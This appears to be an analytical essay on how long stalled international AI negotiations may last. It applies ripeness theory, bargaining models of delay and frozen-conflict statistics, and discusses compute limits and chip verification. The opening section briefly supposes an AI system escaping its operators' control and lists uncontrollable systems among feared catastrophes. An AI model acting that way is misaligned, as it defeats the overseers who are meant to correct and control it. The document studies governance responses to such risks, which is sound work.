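# How long deadlocked international AI negotiations are likely to last

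## What the stalled AI talks are about and what would count as a break

International negotiations on artificial intelligence (AI) are talks in which governments, and sometimes the companies that build AI systems, try to agree on rules for the technology. The oldest began in Geneva in 2014 and concern weapons that pick and attack targets without a human decision. More talks have started since, and most have produced either a mandate to keep talking or a non-binding text. Whether such a deadlock will end soon depends on what the parties want to agree on, why they find it hard, and what counts as an agreement. Much of the apparent disagreement about the prospects is about what counts as an agreement.

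The talks run in four arenas:

- Autonomous weapons: the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty, meet in Geneva under a consensus rule, so any one of them can block a decision.
- The United States and China: the two governments talk directly, mostly around meetings of their presidents.
- Summits and the United Nations: a series of AI summits that Britain opened in 2023 runs alongside UN bodies.
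- Companies: the leading AI developers make pledges about testing, safety and slowing down.

### What an agreement would contain

The least demanding proposal is incident notification. A company or government would tell others when something goes badly wrong, for example when thieves copy a model or a system escapes its operators' control. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, recommends a reporting window of about 72 hours, which New York has already written into state law. Washington and Beijing moved toward this in September 2026, when they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

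The talks also cover human control of weapons. In Geneva, states are trying to settle which autonomous weapons humanitarian law forbids and which only need rules. The question between the United States and China is narrower. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the two presidents had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

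Governments also want developers to test powerful models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and several have started without waiting for a treaty. In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme that would give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before its release.

Limits on training go much further. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, describes a strict version in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move every large cluster of AI chips into monitored data centres, track the production of new chips, and restrict research that lets developers reach the same ability with less computation. Rivals would be able to check all of it. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare in *How to Catch a GPU*, four name a ceiling, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The lowest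 is a hundredth of the roughly 10²⁶ that regulators in several countries now treat as the mark of a frontier model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that a ceiling would not stop progress altogether, because better data and algorithms would still improve models trained beneath it.

The GCSP article argues that the major powers now worry about the same few catastrophes: AI-driven cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that nobody can control. That may be true, but governments can share these worries without agreeing to common rules, as the headline of a November Euronews article illustrates: *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

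### Why rivals find it hard

A state that slows down alone loses ground to any rival that does not. Finke puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, and a lead that short is easy to lose. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a game between a leader and a follower six months behind. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up rather than six, because most of its early progress (81% in the baseline) comes from knowledge that leaks out of the leader's laboratories, and there is less to learn this way as the gap closes.

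If both countries stop racing, both do better, because the risk of catastrophe falls and neither loses its position. But each is tempted to continue in secret while claiming to have stopped. Gan's condition for a workable deal is that the monitoring needed to deter cheating must cost no more than either country gains from cooperating. Even if that condition holds, mutual racing remains a stable outcome, because a country that expects its rival to race has good reason to race too.

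A pause also becomes harder to sustain over time. Computing power keeps growing during it, so a secret programme launched late reaches the frozen frontier faster than one launched early, and leaves the other side less time to respond. With Gan's baseline numbers, the two countries would willingly keep to the pause for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out a deal from the start. These figures rest on assumed national payoffs, so they are poor guides to actual dates, but they show how much a deal depends on the cost of monitoring. Monitoring may be a bigger obstacle than the model allows, because Gan counts only the resources it uses up. Gan acknowledges an argument by Coe and Vaynman that the openness a state needs to prove its compliance can itself endanger the state.

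Distrust can do the same damage even when there is no race. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), China may not be racing now but may feel compelled to start if Americans keep describing the two countries as being in a race.

Rivals have overcome this kind of suspicion before, when they were frightened enough. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban Missile Crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or more, and argues that fear on this scale persuaded states to admit international nuclear inspectors. It is far from clear that today's leaders fear AI that much. They also have more to give up, because nuclear weapons have mainly military value, whereas *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that economic competition would drive AI development even if militaries held back.

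Another issue is verification, or how parties check that others keep an agreement. Watching declared data centres looks manageable. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) rates physical inspections and security cameras as feasible within two years. Koopmanschap and Barten think states could also track new chips, because so few firms make them. Hidden chips are the weak point. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, but that still leaves roughly a million unaccounted for.

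Satellites can find hidden sites only if they are large. A facility with the power of 10,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. In the one test that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program reading satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container. Hidden sites could also get smaller over time, since Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given ability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. Ten thousand chips is about the smallest number that satellites reliably detect. If a dangerous model needs 100,000 chips today, a run of the same length would need only 10,000 after about two years at the slow end of that range, or about seven months at the fast end.

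Inspectors might not be allowed in, in any case. States may refuse to open military data centres or classified research programmes, and others can't tell from a refusal whether they are hiding anything. Barnett also argues against waiting, because once a developer has trained a dangerous model, no one can prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

### Deadlock, slow progress and abandonment

Diplomats use the word "deadlock" loosely. Narlikar (2012), in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of *Deadlocks in Multilateral Negotiations*, calls deadlocks "the still points of all negotiation". InforMEA's *Stalemate*, an entry in a UN glossary for negotiators, gives a more precise definition, in which talks make no progress "and no possible solution is in sight". The second half of that definition is hard to apply because it requires a judgement about the future, which can soon prove wrong. American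 and Soviet talks on intermediate-range missiles stalled in 1986 over the American missile-defence programme, as the US State Department's *Milestones* recounts, but the two sides signed a treaty in December 1987.

A deadlock is a negotiation that continues, or formally exists, without the parties moving closer on the main disputed point. An outsider can tell it from slow progress by comparing what the parties said on that point at two dates. If the United States had rejected every binding rule on autonomous weapons and now accepted one, that would be progress, however slow. A new chairman or a longer agenda would not end the deadlock.

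A deadlock breaks when the parties reach an agreement. Talks can also be abandoned without one, because the mandate lapses or a party essential to the deal leaves for good. Counting abandoned talks as breaks would make deadlocks seem easier to resolve than they are.

The AI talks are in trouble for familiar reasons. Narlikar's book tested six explanations of deadlock, which the University of Cambridge lists as a better alternative to the deal, mistrust caused by uncertainty, an even balance of power, badly designed institutions, concern about fairness, and domestic pressure. It found that the balance of power was the most frequent cause, followed closely by domestic pressure.

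### Four levels of agreement

An agreement can end a deadlock at any of four levels.

1. A mandate to keep talking. In November 2026 the states in the weapons talks agreed to spend two years on "the elaboration of an international instrument", as The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reported.
2. A non-binding text. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that the most capable AI systems could cause serious harm, and took on no legal duty.
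3. A binding treaty. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is the first on AI, and Council of Europe (2026) counted 21 signatories in June.
4. Binding limits with verification. The treaty of 1987 on intermediate-range missiles gave each superpower the right to inspect the other's sites, and the two destroyed 2,692 missiles by June 1991, according to Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

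The top two levels can be far apart. States have been bound by the Biological Weapons Convention for half a century but have never agreed on how to verify it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) treats this difficulty as a parallel to AI.

A treaty can also be finished before it binds anyone. Negotiators finished the Council of Europe convention in May 2024, but it takes effect only after five ratifications, including three from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie* records one ratification between March 2025 and June 2026, the European Union's. The deadlock, if there was one, still ended in 2024, because the parties agreed on the text then.

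The weapons talks have already broken their deadlock over a mandate, but not over a binding treaty. During the same conference, 98 states backed a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the United States and Russia are reluctant, and every state has a veto. Some governments would not accept the verb "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate". The diplomats could agree on a mandate because they left the question of a treaty open, so the conference president could announce a result while campaigners called it "watered-down".

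The levels are nested, since every treaty with inspections is also a treaty. Reaching a higher level by a given date is therefore no more likely than reaching a lower one. A forecaster who gives 80% to "an agreement on AI" by 2030 and one who gives 3% may hold the same views, if the first means a joint statement and the second means an inspection regime.

### Four statistical terms

The ending rate, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per year that a deadlock still running will end. Small rates add up more slowly than people tend to expect. At 1% a month, the chance of an ending within a year is about 11%. If the rate stays at 5% a year, 60% of deadlocks are still running after ten years, and half last longer than thirteen.

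A censored case is one that is still running when the data stop, so its full length is unknown. Leaving such cases out makes deadlocks look shorter than they are. In an invented set of five deadlocks, for example, three ended after 2, 4 and 6 years, and two are still going after 20 and 30. The three finished cases average four years, and three endings in 12 years of deadlock suggest a rate of 25% a year. Including the unfinished cases gives three endings in 62 years, or about 5% a year.

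A base rate is how often an outcome has occurred in comparable past cases. If 4 of 20 similar treaty talks produced a treaty within ten years, the base rate is 20%. The comparison group has to include talks that failed. Finke surveys eight well-known arms and environmental agreements to see how states arrange to leave them. The list suits that purpose, but it can't provide a base rate for success because it excludes talks that never produced a treaty.

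Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the forecast events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten agreements a 70% chance and seven come about, the forecaster is well calibrated. If only four do, the forecaster has overpredicted agreement. Someone who quotes the base rate every time can be well calibrated without being able to tell a promising negotiation from a hopeless one.

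### Choosing the start date

All of these measures need a start date for the deadlock, and that date is often open to argument. The weapons talks began as informal meetings in 2014, a formal group of government experts first met in 2017, and the present mandate dates from November 2026. In December 2026 the talks are therefore twelve years, nine years or two weeks old, depending on the start date. If states sign a binding treaty in November 2028, the recorded wait will be fourteen, eleven or two years. A researcher who had only this case would infer an ending rate of 7% a year from the fourteen-year wait and 50% from the two-year wait.

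The definition of deadlock helps to choose which talks to measure. A deadlock begins when the parties stop moving closer on the main disputed point, which may be well after the talks open. A new mandate restarts the count only if it settles that point. The November mandate did not, since the states that resist binding rules still resist them, so the treaty deadlock is still counted from its original start. Researchers have so far discussed verified limits on training more than diplomats have, and negotiations on them have hardly begun, so there is no deadlock to measure yet.

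## Ripeness theory and bargaining models of delay

When a deadlock breaks, it is often on terms that someone proposed years earlier. The political scientist William Zartman concludes in *Ripeness* (2000) that timing matters as well as substance. Parties settle only once their own attempts to get what they want have failed and the situation has become uncomfortable and damaging, which makes the old proposals look attractive. Game theorists have studied the same delays by asking how long each side benefits from holding out for better terms. Their models estimate how long a deadlock will last, whereas Zartman's theory gives only the conditions for it to break, but the models rely on strong assumptions.

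### Push and pull

In Zartman's theory, a conflict is ripe when both parties believe that they are in a mutually hurting stalemate and that there is a way out. In a mutually hurting stalemate, neither side can win by continuing, and continuing is painful for both. The pain need not be equal, and the two sides may feel it for different reasons. Seeing a way out means believing that a negotiated solution is possible and that the other side is also willing to look for one. The stalemate pushes the parties towards talks, and the way out pulls them.

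El Salvador's civil war is an example of this push. In November 1989 the rebels launched their largest offensive and fought their way into the capital, but they did not topple the government or set off a popular uprising. Alvaro de Soto, who mediated for the United Nations, recalled that the rebels learned from the offensive that they could not take power by force, and the country's elites learned that the army could not protect them. Serious negotiation became possible after that. The American mediator Chester Crocker described the fighting around Namibia, the theory's model case, in much the same way.

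Zartman also argues that a hurting stalemate changes the game the parties see themselves playing from a prisoner's dilemma to chicken. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side would rather keep fighting than be the only one to give way. In chicken, mutual fighting is the worst outcome for each side, so each would give way alone if it had to.

A catastrophe can bring parties to a hurting stalemate sooner. Zartman calls a stalemate without one a plateau, a flat stretch with no relief in sight, and calls the catastrophe a precipice, where things suddenly get much worse. A recent disaster serves as a warning and an approaching one as a deadline. Parties can reach a hurting stalemate without either, but the prospect of disaster can be enough even when they are suffering little. The negotiators in South Africa from 1990 to 1994 acted on what they expected to happen rather than on the casualties they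 already had.

Ripeness depends on what the parties believe. A hurting stalemate exists if leaders think they are at an impasse, even on flimsy evidence, but not if they refuse to see an impasse that is obvious to everyone else. Experienced diplomats disagree about particular cases. After visiting Belgrade in June 1991, US Secretary of State James Baker reported that the Yugoslav parties did not yet feel enough urgency or danger for serious talks. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the end of the Bosnian war, called this a crucial misreading.

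Pain can even strengthen resistance. During the hostage crisis that began in 1979, American officials expected pressure to make Iran negotiate, but Iran's leaders treated the pressure as proof that they were right to hold out. Zartman thinks that people who see a struggle as sacred take longer to reach a ripe moment, though they too tire eventually. This makes the theory harder to use, because the same sanctions or threats may bring a settlement closer in one country and delay it in another, and an outsider may not know which to expect.

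### Necessary but not sufficient

Zartman presents ripeness as necessary but not sufficient for serious negotiation. The parties or a mediator still have to seize the moment. If they do not, it can pass, because the parties lose faith in talks or start hoping for victory again.

Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a deadlock is ripe in one year out of five and that the parties settle in one ripe year out of four. The chance of settlement is then 5% a year overall. A forecaster who correctly recognises a ripe year should raise the estimate to 25%, and in an unripe year the estimate should be close to zero. Recognising ripeness therefore improves a forecast, but it is not enough to justify a confident prediction of agreement.

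Early versions of the theory also held that, for a conflict to be ripe, each side must have a valid spokesman, someone whom the party accepts as its representative and who can make it comply. Zartman later dropped this from the definition of ripeness because it concerns how a party is organised rather than what it believes, but he still considers it necessary for productive talks. He discusses Stephen Stedman's study of the negotiations that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe, which found that soldiers matter most within each party. Stedman also found that a new leader may see a stalemate where the previous one, in the same circumstances, did not, and that leaders sometimes fear rivals at home more than the enemy.

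Ripeness theory explains why serious talks start. To finish them, the parties have to turn their vague sense of a way out into a mutually enticing opportunity, an offer that both sides prefer to the present situation. In a later chapter, *Ripeness revisited*, Zartman warns that parties who sign only to relieve the pain tend to stop at a ceasefire. They go back to fighting when one of them thinks it can break the stalemate, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975.

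The same chapter describes a "soft, stable, self-serving stalemate", which may be more common than either a ripe moment or an open war. Nobody is winning, but nobody is suffering much, and the absence of a solution keeps every option open. Because settling would mean taking a risk to escape a situation the parties can live with, such a deadlock might last indefinitely.

Parties can be in talks without being ripe. Governments also negotiate to gain time, calm outside critics or rearm, and Zartman concedes that sincere and insincere motives can be hard to separate even for the people who have them. A government gives up little by agreeing to keep talking, so a forum can renew its mandate for years without any party believing that it must settle.

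### Looking at each side separately

Because two parties rarely become ready to negotiate at the same moment, the psychologist Dean Pruitt rewrote the theory around the individual party in *Whither Ripeness Theory?* (2005). In his readiness theory, a party's readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that negotiation will succeed. Both can vary by degree, whereas in Zartman's theory a stalemate is either hurting or not.

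The two variables correspond roughly to the push and the pull, but treating each party separately makes certain failures easier to describe. One government may badly want a dispute to end but refuse to negotiate because it expects the other side to cheat, while its rival may be sure that a deal is available but see no reason to hurry. An observer who asked only whether the conflict was ripe would answer no and miss that the first government needs reassurance and the second needs a reason to act.

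Pruitt (2015) studied how optimism developed before three settlements: the Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians and South Africa's negotiations over apartheid, both in 1993, and the Good Friday Agreement of 1998 in Northern Ireland. Pruitt treats motivation and optimism as critical preconditions for entering talks, but allows that parties may negotiate without optimism if third parties press hard enough for a settlement.

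Pruitt thinks that readiness theory fits more historical cases than ripeness theory. That is plausible, but a theory with two conditions that can be met to varying degrees will fit more cases than one whose conditions must be fully met. Cantekin (2016), in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, suggests using readiness theory first to understand each party, then ripeness theory to see whether both are ready at the same time. That order seems right for AI talks too, since the governments in them have very different reasons to want a deal. Neither theory was designed for negotiations among many states with vetoes, and both explain past settlements better than they predict new ones.

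### Does the theory survive testing?

Several critics have called Zartman's theory circular, because it explains nothing if the only proof that a moment was ripe is that a settlement followed. Zartman replies that researchers can identify ripeness without knowing the result. They can look for statements by leaders that the situation is unbearable or that the other side might make a deal, and compare these statements with casualties, costs and the military balance. Some ripe moments also pass without a settlement, so ripeness and settlement cannot be the same thing.

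This answers the logical charge, but the theory is still hard to test in practice. Researchers usually look for expressions of pain after they know that a settlement happened, and leaders in most long conflicts say at some point that things cannot go on. Zartman also admits that the theory does not show when a party will stop trying to break out of the stalemate and begin to give in. The theory is even harder to refute because it covers only "serious" negotiations. When talks open without a hurting stalemate and fail, a defender can always say that they were never serious.

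A conflict that Zartman did not use to build the theory is a fairer test of it. *The Resolution of the Cambodian Conflict* (Amer, 2007) tests the theory on the war that followed Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in December 1978 and formally ended with the Paris agreements of October 1991. The war combined three conflicts. Cambodian factions fought each other, Vietnam faced its South-East Asian neighbours, and the Soviet Union backed one side while China and the United States backed the other.

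Amer finds some support for ripeness theory in the talks among the Cambodian factions. After the last Vietnamese troops left in September 1989, neither the government in Phnom Penh nor its opponents could win, but neither side faced defeat and both could bear the situation. Months of talks made no progress. Then, between late June and September 1991, the factions settled most of their main disputes. China and Vietnam were making peace at the time, and the factions may have expected to lose the foreign support they depended on. They may have seen a hurting stalemate coming, though they were not yet in one. Amer is cautious about this explanation because it relies on guesses about what the factions believed.

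The behavior of the outside powers does not fit ripeness theory. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on a framework for peace in Cambodia in August 1990, when the war was not seriously hurting them. They wanted better relations with one another, and Cambodia had become a nuisance. Amer concludes that the theory has no explanatory value for the outside powers, and therefore none for the conflict as a whole.

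That verdict may be a little harsh. Zartman allows that parties occasionally settle because the issue no longer justifies bad relations, and counts this as a pull without a push. But Cambodia does weaken the claim that such cases hardly ever occur. It also shows that local fighters and their patrons can be ready to settle at different times, and that a change in the patrons' wider relations can move the whole conflict. Parties may reach an agreement because they want something else from each other, even when the dispute is no more painful than before.

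### Forcing a ripe moment

If pain makes parties negotiate, a mediator might be tempted to inflict it. Zartman is uneasy about this, remarking that the ripe moment becomes "the godchild of brinkmanship", but he lists NATO's 1995 bombing of Bosnian Serb positions as one way outsiders have created a stalemate.

Military pressure helped end the war in Bosnia, but it first led the Bosnian Serbs to escalate. From 1994 the United States helped the Bosnian Muslims and Croats to arm, and NATO gradually stepped up its air strikes. The Bosnian Serbs saw the balance turning against them and moved quickly to take Muslim enclaves they had left alone for most of the war. At Srebrenica in July 1995 they murdered about 8,000 men. By the autumn they had lost so much territory under the same pressure that they were willing to negotiate, and the parties reached a peace agreement at Dayton in November.

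It is hard to say whether Dayton confirms the theory. Zartman sees a hurting stalemate there, because the Serbs had suffered a temporary setback and the Muslims and Croats could not sustain their advance. But they were still gaining ground, and the Bosnian president gave way only after American officials threatened to withdraw their support. A defender of the theory could say that the threat created the stalemate, while a critic could say that one side was neither blocked nor hurting. If ripeness is this hard to judge in a well-known case, outsiders will probably find it hard to recognise in talks behind closed doors.

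In Rwanda, the pressure contributed to genocide. Foreign donors pushed the Hutu-led government into the Arusha accords of August 1993, which gave Tutsi rebels half the officer posts and 40% of the ranks in a merged army, although Tutsi were about 15% of the population even with refugees included. Hutu extremists saw the terms as a surrender and armed irregular forces. After the president died in April 1994, they killed about half a million Tutsi.

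Kosovo followed a similar pattern on a smaller scale. About 1,500 people had died there by September 1998. NATO began bombing in March 1999, after Yugoslavia rejected a plan that would have let Kosovo vote on independence. Within weeks Yugoslav forces killed about 10,000 ethnic Albanians and drove out some 850,000.

Nobody can know how much of this violence would have happened anyway. But in all three countries outsiders threatened something that one party considered vital, that party was able to attack civilians, and too few foreign troops were present to stop it. Extra pressure may lead a party to settle or to act while it still can.

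### Holding out for better terms

Ripeness theory does not explain why parties who would both gain from a deal keep waiting. James Fearon argues in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that there is almost always more than one deal that both would prefer to none. They disagree about which is best, so each waits for the other to concede.

Fearon models deadlock as a war of attrition, a contest in which both sides suffer losses for as long as they stay in and whoever quits first loses the prize. Suppose each side loses c for every year without agreement, and getting its own terms instead of the other side's is worth G to it over all the future years in which the terms will apply. A government deciding whether to wait a little longer compares what it would lose by waiting with G multiplied by the chance that the other side gives in during that time.

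A government should keep waiting if the other side is likely to concede at a rate above c/G a year, and concede at once if the rate is lower. Both sides therefore keep waiting, uncertain of the result, only if each concedes at a rate of exactly c/G. The deadlock ends when either side concedes, which happens at a combined rate of 2c/G a year, so its expected length is G/(2c) years.

With G = 10 and c = 1, each side concedes at a rate of 10% a year, the deadlock ends at a rate of 20% a year, and the expected delay is five years. The table doubles each number in turn.

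| Value of better terms (G) | Yearly cost of delay (c) | Ending rate per year | Expected delay | Still running after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20% | 5 years | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 10% | 10 years | 37% |
| 10 | 2 | 40% | 2.5 years | 2% |
| 20 | 2 | 20% | 5 years | 14% |

Doubling the stake doubles the expected delay, and doubling the cost of delay halves it. If both double, the expected delay stays the same, so a rising cost shortens a dispute only if it grows faster than the stake. In Fearon's own example the stake is also 10, but delay costs each side 5 a year, so the expected delay is only one year and the parties settle within a year about 63% of the time.

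In this model, the chance that a deadlock ends in a given year stays the same however long it has lasted. In the first row, a deadlock that has already lasted five years is expected to last another five. The parties have not become wiser or more tired, since they cannot recover past losses and face the same choice as before.

The simplest version implausibly predicts that the country that suffers less from delay is more likely to give in first. Each side concedes at whatever rate keeps the other undecided, so its rate depends on the other side's costs. Suppose that delay costs one country 1 a year and the other 3, with G still at 10. The country with the lower cost then concedes at a rate of 30% a year and the other at 10%, so the lower-cost country gives in first three times out of four.

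Fearon gets a more sensible result by assuming that each government knows its own cost but not its rival's. Suppose G is still 10, the discount rate (the rate at which governments mark down future benefits) is 10% a year, and each side's cost is anywhere between 1 and 2 a year. A government whose cost is 2 then gives in immediately, one with a cost of 1.5 holds out for about four years, and one with a cost of 1.1 for about seventeen. A government therefore shows its rival that its cost is low by holding out.

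In this version, the governments that suffer most from a deadlock drop out early, so those still holding out tend to be tough. The rate at which deadlocks end starts at 40% a year and falls towards 20%. A forecaster should therefore expect a deadlock that has already lasted a long time to continue for longer than a new one would.

The formula applies only to some kinds of bargaining. It assumes just two possible deals, but real negotiators can usually split the difference. In models where they can do so freely and know each other's interests, they typically agree at once. Long standoffs are possible if they are unsure about each other, but theorists have not settled under what conditions. Even the two-deal game has other possible outcomes in which one side is likely to give way at the start, so G/(2c) is an upper estimate. However, Fearon points out that governments often do wait for the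 other side to move first, partly because a new offer takes so much domestic bargaining. Economists studying strikes have also found that war-of-attrition models fit their data better than models with a continuous exchange of offers.

Some delays have other causes, such as the complexity of the issue, scientific disagreement or the time it takes to build a coalition at home. The formula is best used to estimate whether a change in circumstances would lengthen or shorten a delay, and roughly by how much, rather than to predict when a deadlock will end.

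### Why lasting agreements take longer

The stake G grows with the time that the terms will last. If the better terms are worth 1 a year forever, they are worth 10 to a government that discounts the future at 10% a year and 20 to one that discounts it at 5%. With c = 1, the delay is five years in the first case and ten in the second. Fearon argues that governments that care more about the future have more reason to fight over the terms before they cooperate. He also agrees with the many scholars who had argued that such governments cooperate more readily, because the threat of later retaliation deters them from cheating.

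An agreement that expired after five years would be worth about 3.9 to its winner at the 10% rate, and the expected delay would fall to about two years. This assumes that the next round of bargaining starts afresh. If the first agreement's terms became the starting point for the next round, governments would fight over them almost as hard as over permanent terms.

Fearon finds the pattern in broad comparisons. Territorial settlements are usually permanent, and Russia and Japan have argued over the Kuril Islands for decades, losing trade and investment as a result. Central banks that want to support a currency together agree quickly because their cooperation will be brief. Fearon admits that these cases differ in too many other ways to prove the point.

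A deadlock can end sooner if a holdout risks being left out or if everyone believes a deadline is real. When Britain held up European negotiations in the 1980s, France and Germany could threaten to go ahead without it. Countries can't make that threat within a forum that requires consensus, though they can still negotiate elsewhere without the holdout. In the Kennedy Round of trade talks, the key concessions came only in May 1967, just before the American negotiators' authority from Congress ran out. In the Uruguay Round, negotiators let such deadlines pass three times because they expected an extension.

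This applies only if the parties think a deal would hold. In Fearon's model, an agreement holds only if governments can detect cheating quickly enough and lose enough when cooperation collapses. If they expect every possible deal to fail, they have no reason to bargain hard or make concessions. They may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague, or not negotiate at all.

In the early Cold War, the Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and arms talks in the 1950s were largely for show. Satellites made some limits verifiable in the 1960s, and negotiators then argued over which missiles to count and who would give way. AI talks that produce only declarations may be at the same stage as the 1950s arms talks, in which case the formula for expected delay does not yet apply to them. Better verification would start the hard bargaining, which might still take some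 time.

### When one side expects to grow stronger

The war of attrition model assumes that conditions stay the same over time. A government that expects to be stronger in a few years has much less reason to concede now, because it can get better terms later.

In an invented case, two countries divide something worth 10 a year for ten years. At their present strength, the rising country would get 4 a year and the established one 6, but after three years the rising country will be able to insist on 7. If it signs now and the terms bind for the whole decade, it gets 40 in total. If it waits three years, losing 1 a year, and then takes 7 a year for the remaining seven years, it gets 46, so it will not sign now.

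A looser deal does not solve the problem. If the rising country can reopen the terms after three years, the established country gets 6 a year and then 3, or 39 over ten years. Suppose the established country could instead use its present lead to hold its rival down, in an expensive contest that leaves it with 5 a year and the rival with 2. It would get 50, so it prefers the contest. Yet a lasting deal at 6 and 4 would give them 60 and 40, which is better for both than the contest's 50 and 20. The rising country would promise to keep such a deal to avoid the contest, but it cannot convince the established country that it will keep the promise once it is strong.

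This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides would prefer fails because one of them cannot bind itself to keep it. Fearon made the general argument in *Rationalist Explanations for War* and used it in *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* to help explain why some civil wars last so long. Rebels hesitate to accept peace while the government is weak, because the government will recover and can then break the agreement. The usual remedy, answering a violation with a violation, fails if the injured side has become too weak for its retaliation to matter.

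Sometimes a government waits because it expects to gain by doing so. In June 1955 the US Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not keep up the arms race indefinitely, and that America's greater military potential was "a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". He accepted that the race was costly but thought the Soviets would have to give way first. If the Soviet leaders thought the same about the Americans, one side had to be wrong, but the deadlock could last until that side found out.

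A government that still thinks it can win by waiting is not in a hurting stalemate, however much harm the deadlock does it. Zartman's theory and Fearon's models both imply that such harm ends a deadlock only when governments no longer hope to do better by waiting, or no longer think the possible gain justifies the harm.

### Four questions for a live negotiation

An outsider can turn this into four questions. They need a separate answer for each party, and the answers need updating from time to time because leaders change their minds or are replaced.

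1. Does each side think it cannot win? What matters is whether it expects its position to improve, so forecasts of its own growth tell more than its present strength. A government that believes it will be ahead in three years has a reason to wait for three years.

2. Does each feel the cost? The cost has to fall on the people who decide, and it has to be large compared with what they would give up by accepting the other side's terms. If only the public or some third country suffers, the stalemate may suit both governments well enough.

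3. Does each see a way out? Each side needs to believe that the other would answer a concession with a concession, and that somebody could detect cheating in time to do something about it. A detailed draft treaty is no help if the parties do not believe this.

4. Can its leaders deliver? A president may need a legislature, an army or a few large companies to go along with the deal. If any of them can block it and still hopes to win, the president's own readiness counts for little. In Rhodesia the commanders had to see the stalemate before the politicians could settle.

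## Statistical studies of how long deadlocks last and what ends them

An outsider who cannot tell what the parties believe can still look at how often similar deadlocks have ended. Researchers have measured this for wars that stopped without a peace settlement and for treaties that governments eventually signed. About 2% of the deadlocks left by unsettled wars end each year, while data on signed trade treaties suggest a rate above 40%. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers chose their cases.

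### Forty-two frozen conflicts

A frozen conflict is a dispute that continues after a war with little fighting and no peace settlement. *Frozen conflicts in world politics* (Klosek, Bahenský and colleagues, 2021) identifies 42 of them between 1946 and 2011. Its list, *The Frozen Conflict Dataset*, records each conflict's start year, end year if it has one, and type of ending.

The dataset draws on wars with at least 500 battle deaths from two standard catalogues, the Correlates of War Project and the Uppsala Conflict Data Program. Two coders independently identified what the sides still disagreed about and judged whether they had resolved it by 2011, according to the Peace Research Center Prague. Twenty-five of the conflicts are between recognised states. The other 17 are between a state and a de facto state, a territory that runs its own government and army without general recognition.

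*Between war and peace* (Smetana and Ludvík, 2018) describes three ways a frozen conflict can end. In peaceful thawing, the sides negotiate a compromise, as Egypt and Israel did in 1979. In violent thawing, one side defeats the other so thoroughly that the loser gives up the dispute. A conflict can also wither when an unrelated development makes the disputed issue matter less. In most thaws, though, talks or fighting start, peak and stop, and the conflict freezes again. A new round of negotiations is therefore weak evidence that a frozen conflict is about to end.

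| Outcome by 2011 | Conflicts | Average length in years | Case-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful settlement | 11 | 25.5 | 281 |
| Renewed war | 4 | 12.3 | 49 |
| Withering | 4 | 8.0 | 32 |
| Still running | 23 | 33.0 so far | 760 |
| All | 42 | 26.7 | 1,122 |

Frozen conflicts ended 19 times in 1,122 case-years (a case-year is one conflict running for one year), a rate of 1.7% a year. If that rate stays constant, the chance that a conflict ends within five years is 1 − exp(−5 × 0.017), or about 8%, and half of all frozen conflicts would still be running after 41 years. For peaceful settlements alone, the rate is 1.0% a year and the five-year chance is about 5%.

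Even if the 19 endings were independent events, so small a number would leave a plausible range for the true rate of 1.0% to 2.6% a year, or a 5% to 12% chance over five years. But some of the endings are related. Five date from 2003, when the United States invaded Iraq and so ended, directly or indirectly, Iraq's frozen conflicts with the United States, Britain, Kuwait, Iran and the Kurds. Counting those five as one event leaves 15 endings and a rate of 1.3% a year. Four of the 11 peaceful settlements are also related, because they are China's reconciliations with Britain, Thailand, the United States and South Korea, all of which had fought it in the Korean War.

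The coders also made some debatable choices. They treat Sudan's conflict with its southern rebels as one frozen conflict from 1972 to 2011, although the two sides fought a civil war for 22 of those years. They record Aceh, in Indonesia, as withering, although the government and the rebels signed a peace agreement there in 2005. Counting Aceh as a peaceful ending would hardly change the rate, but the case shows how much the type of ending depends on judgement.

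The peaceful endings also differ in how binding they were. Egypt and Israel signed a binding treaty, but the United States and China issued a joint communiqué, which is closer to a non-binding text, and opened embassies while leaving the status of Taiwan unsettled. The 1.0% figure therefore overstates the rate for binding treaties.

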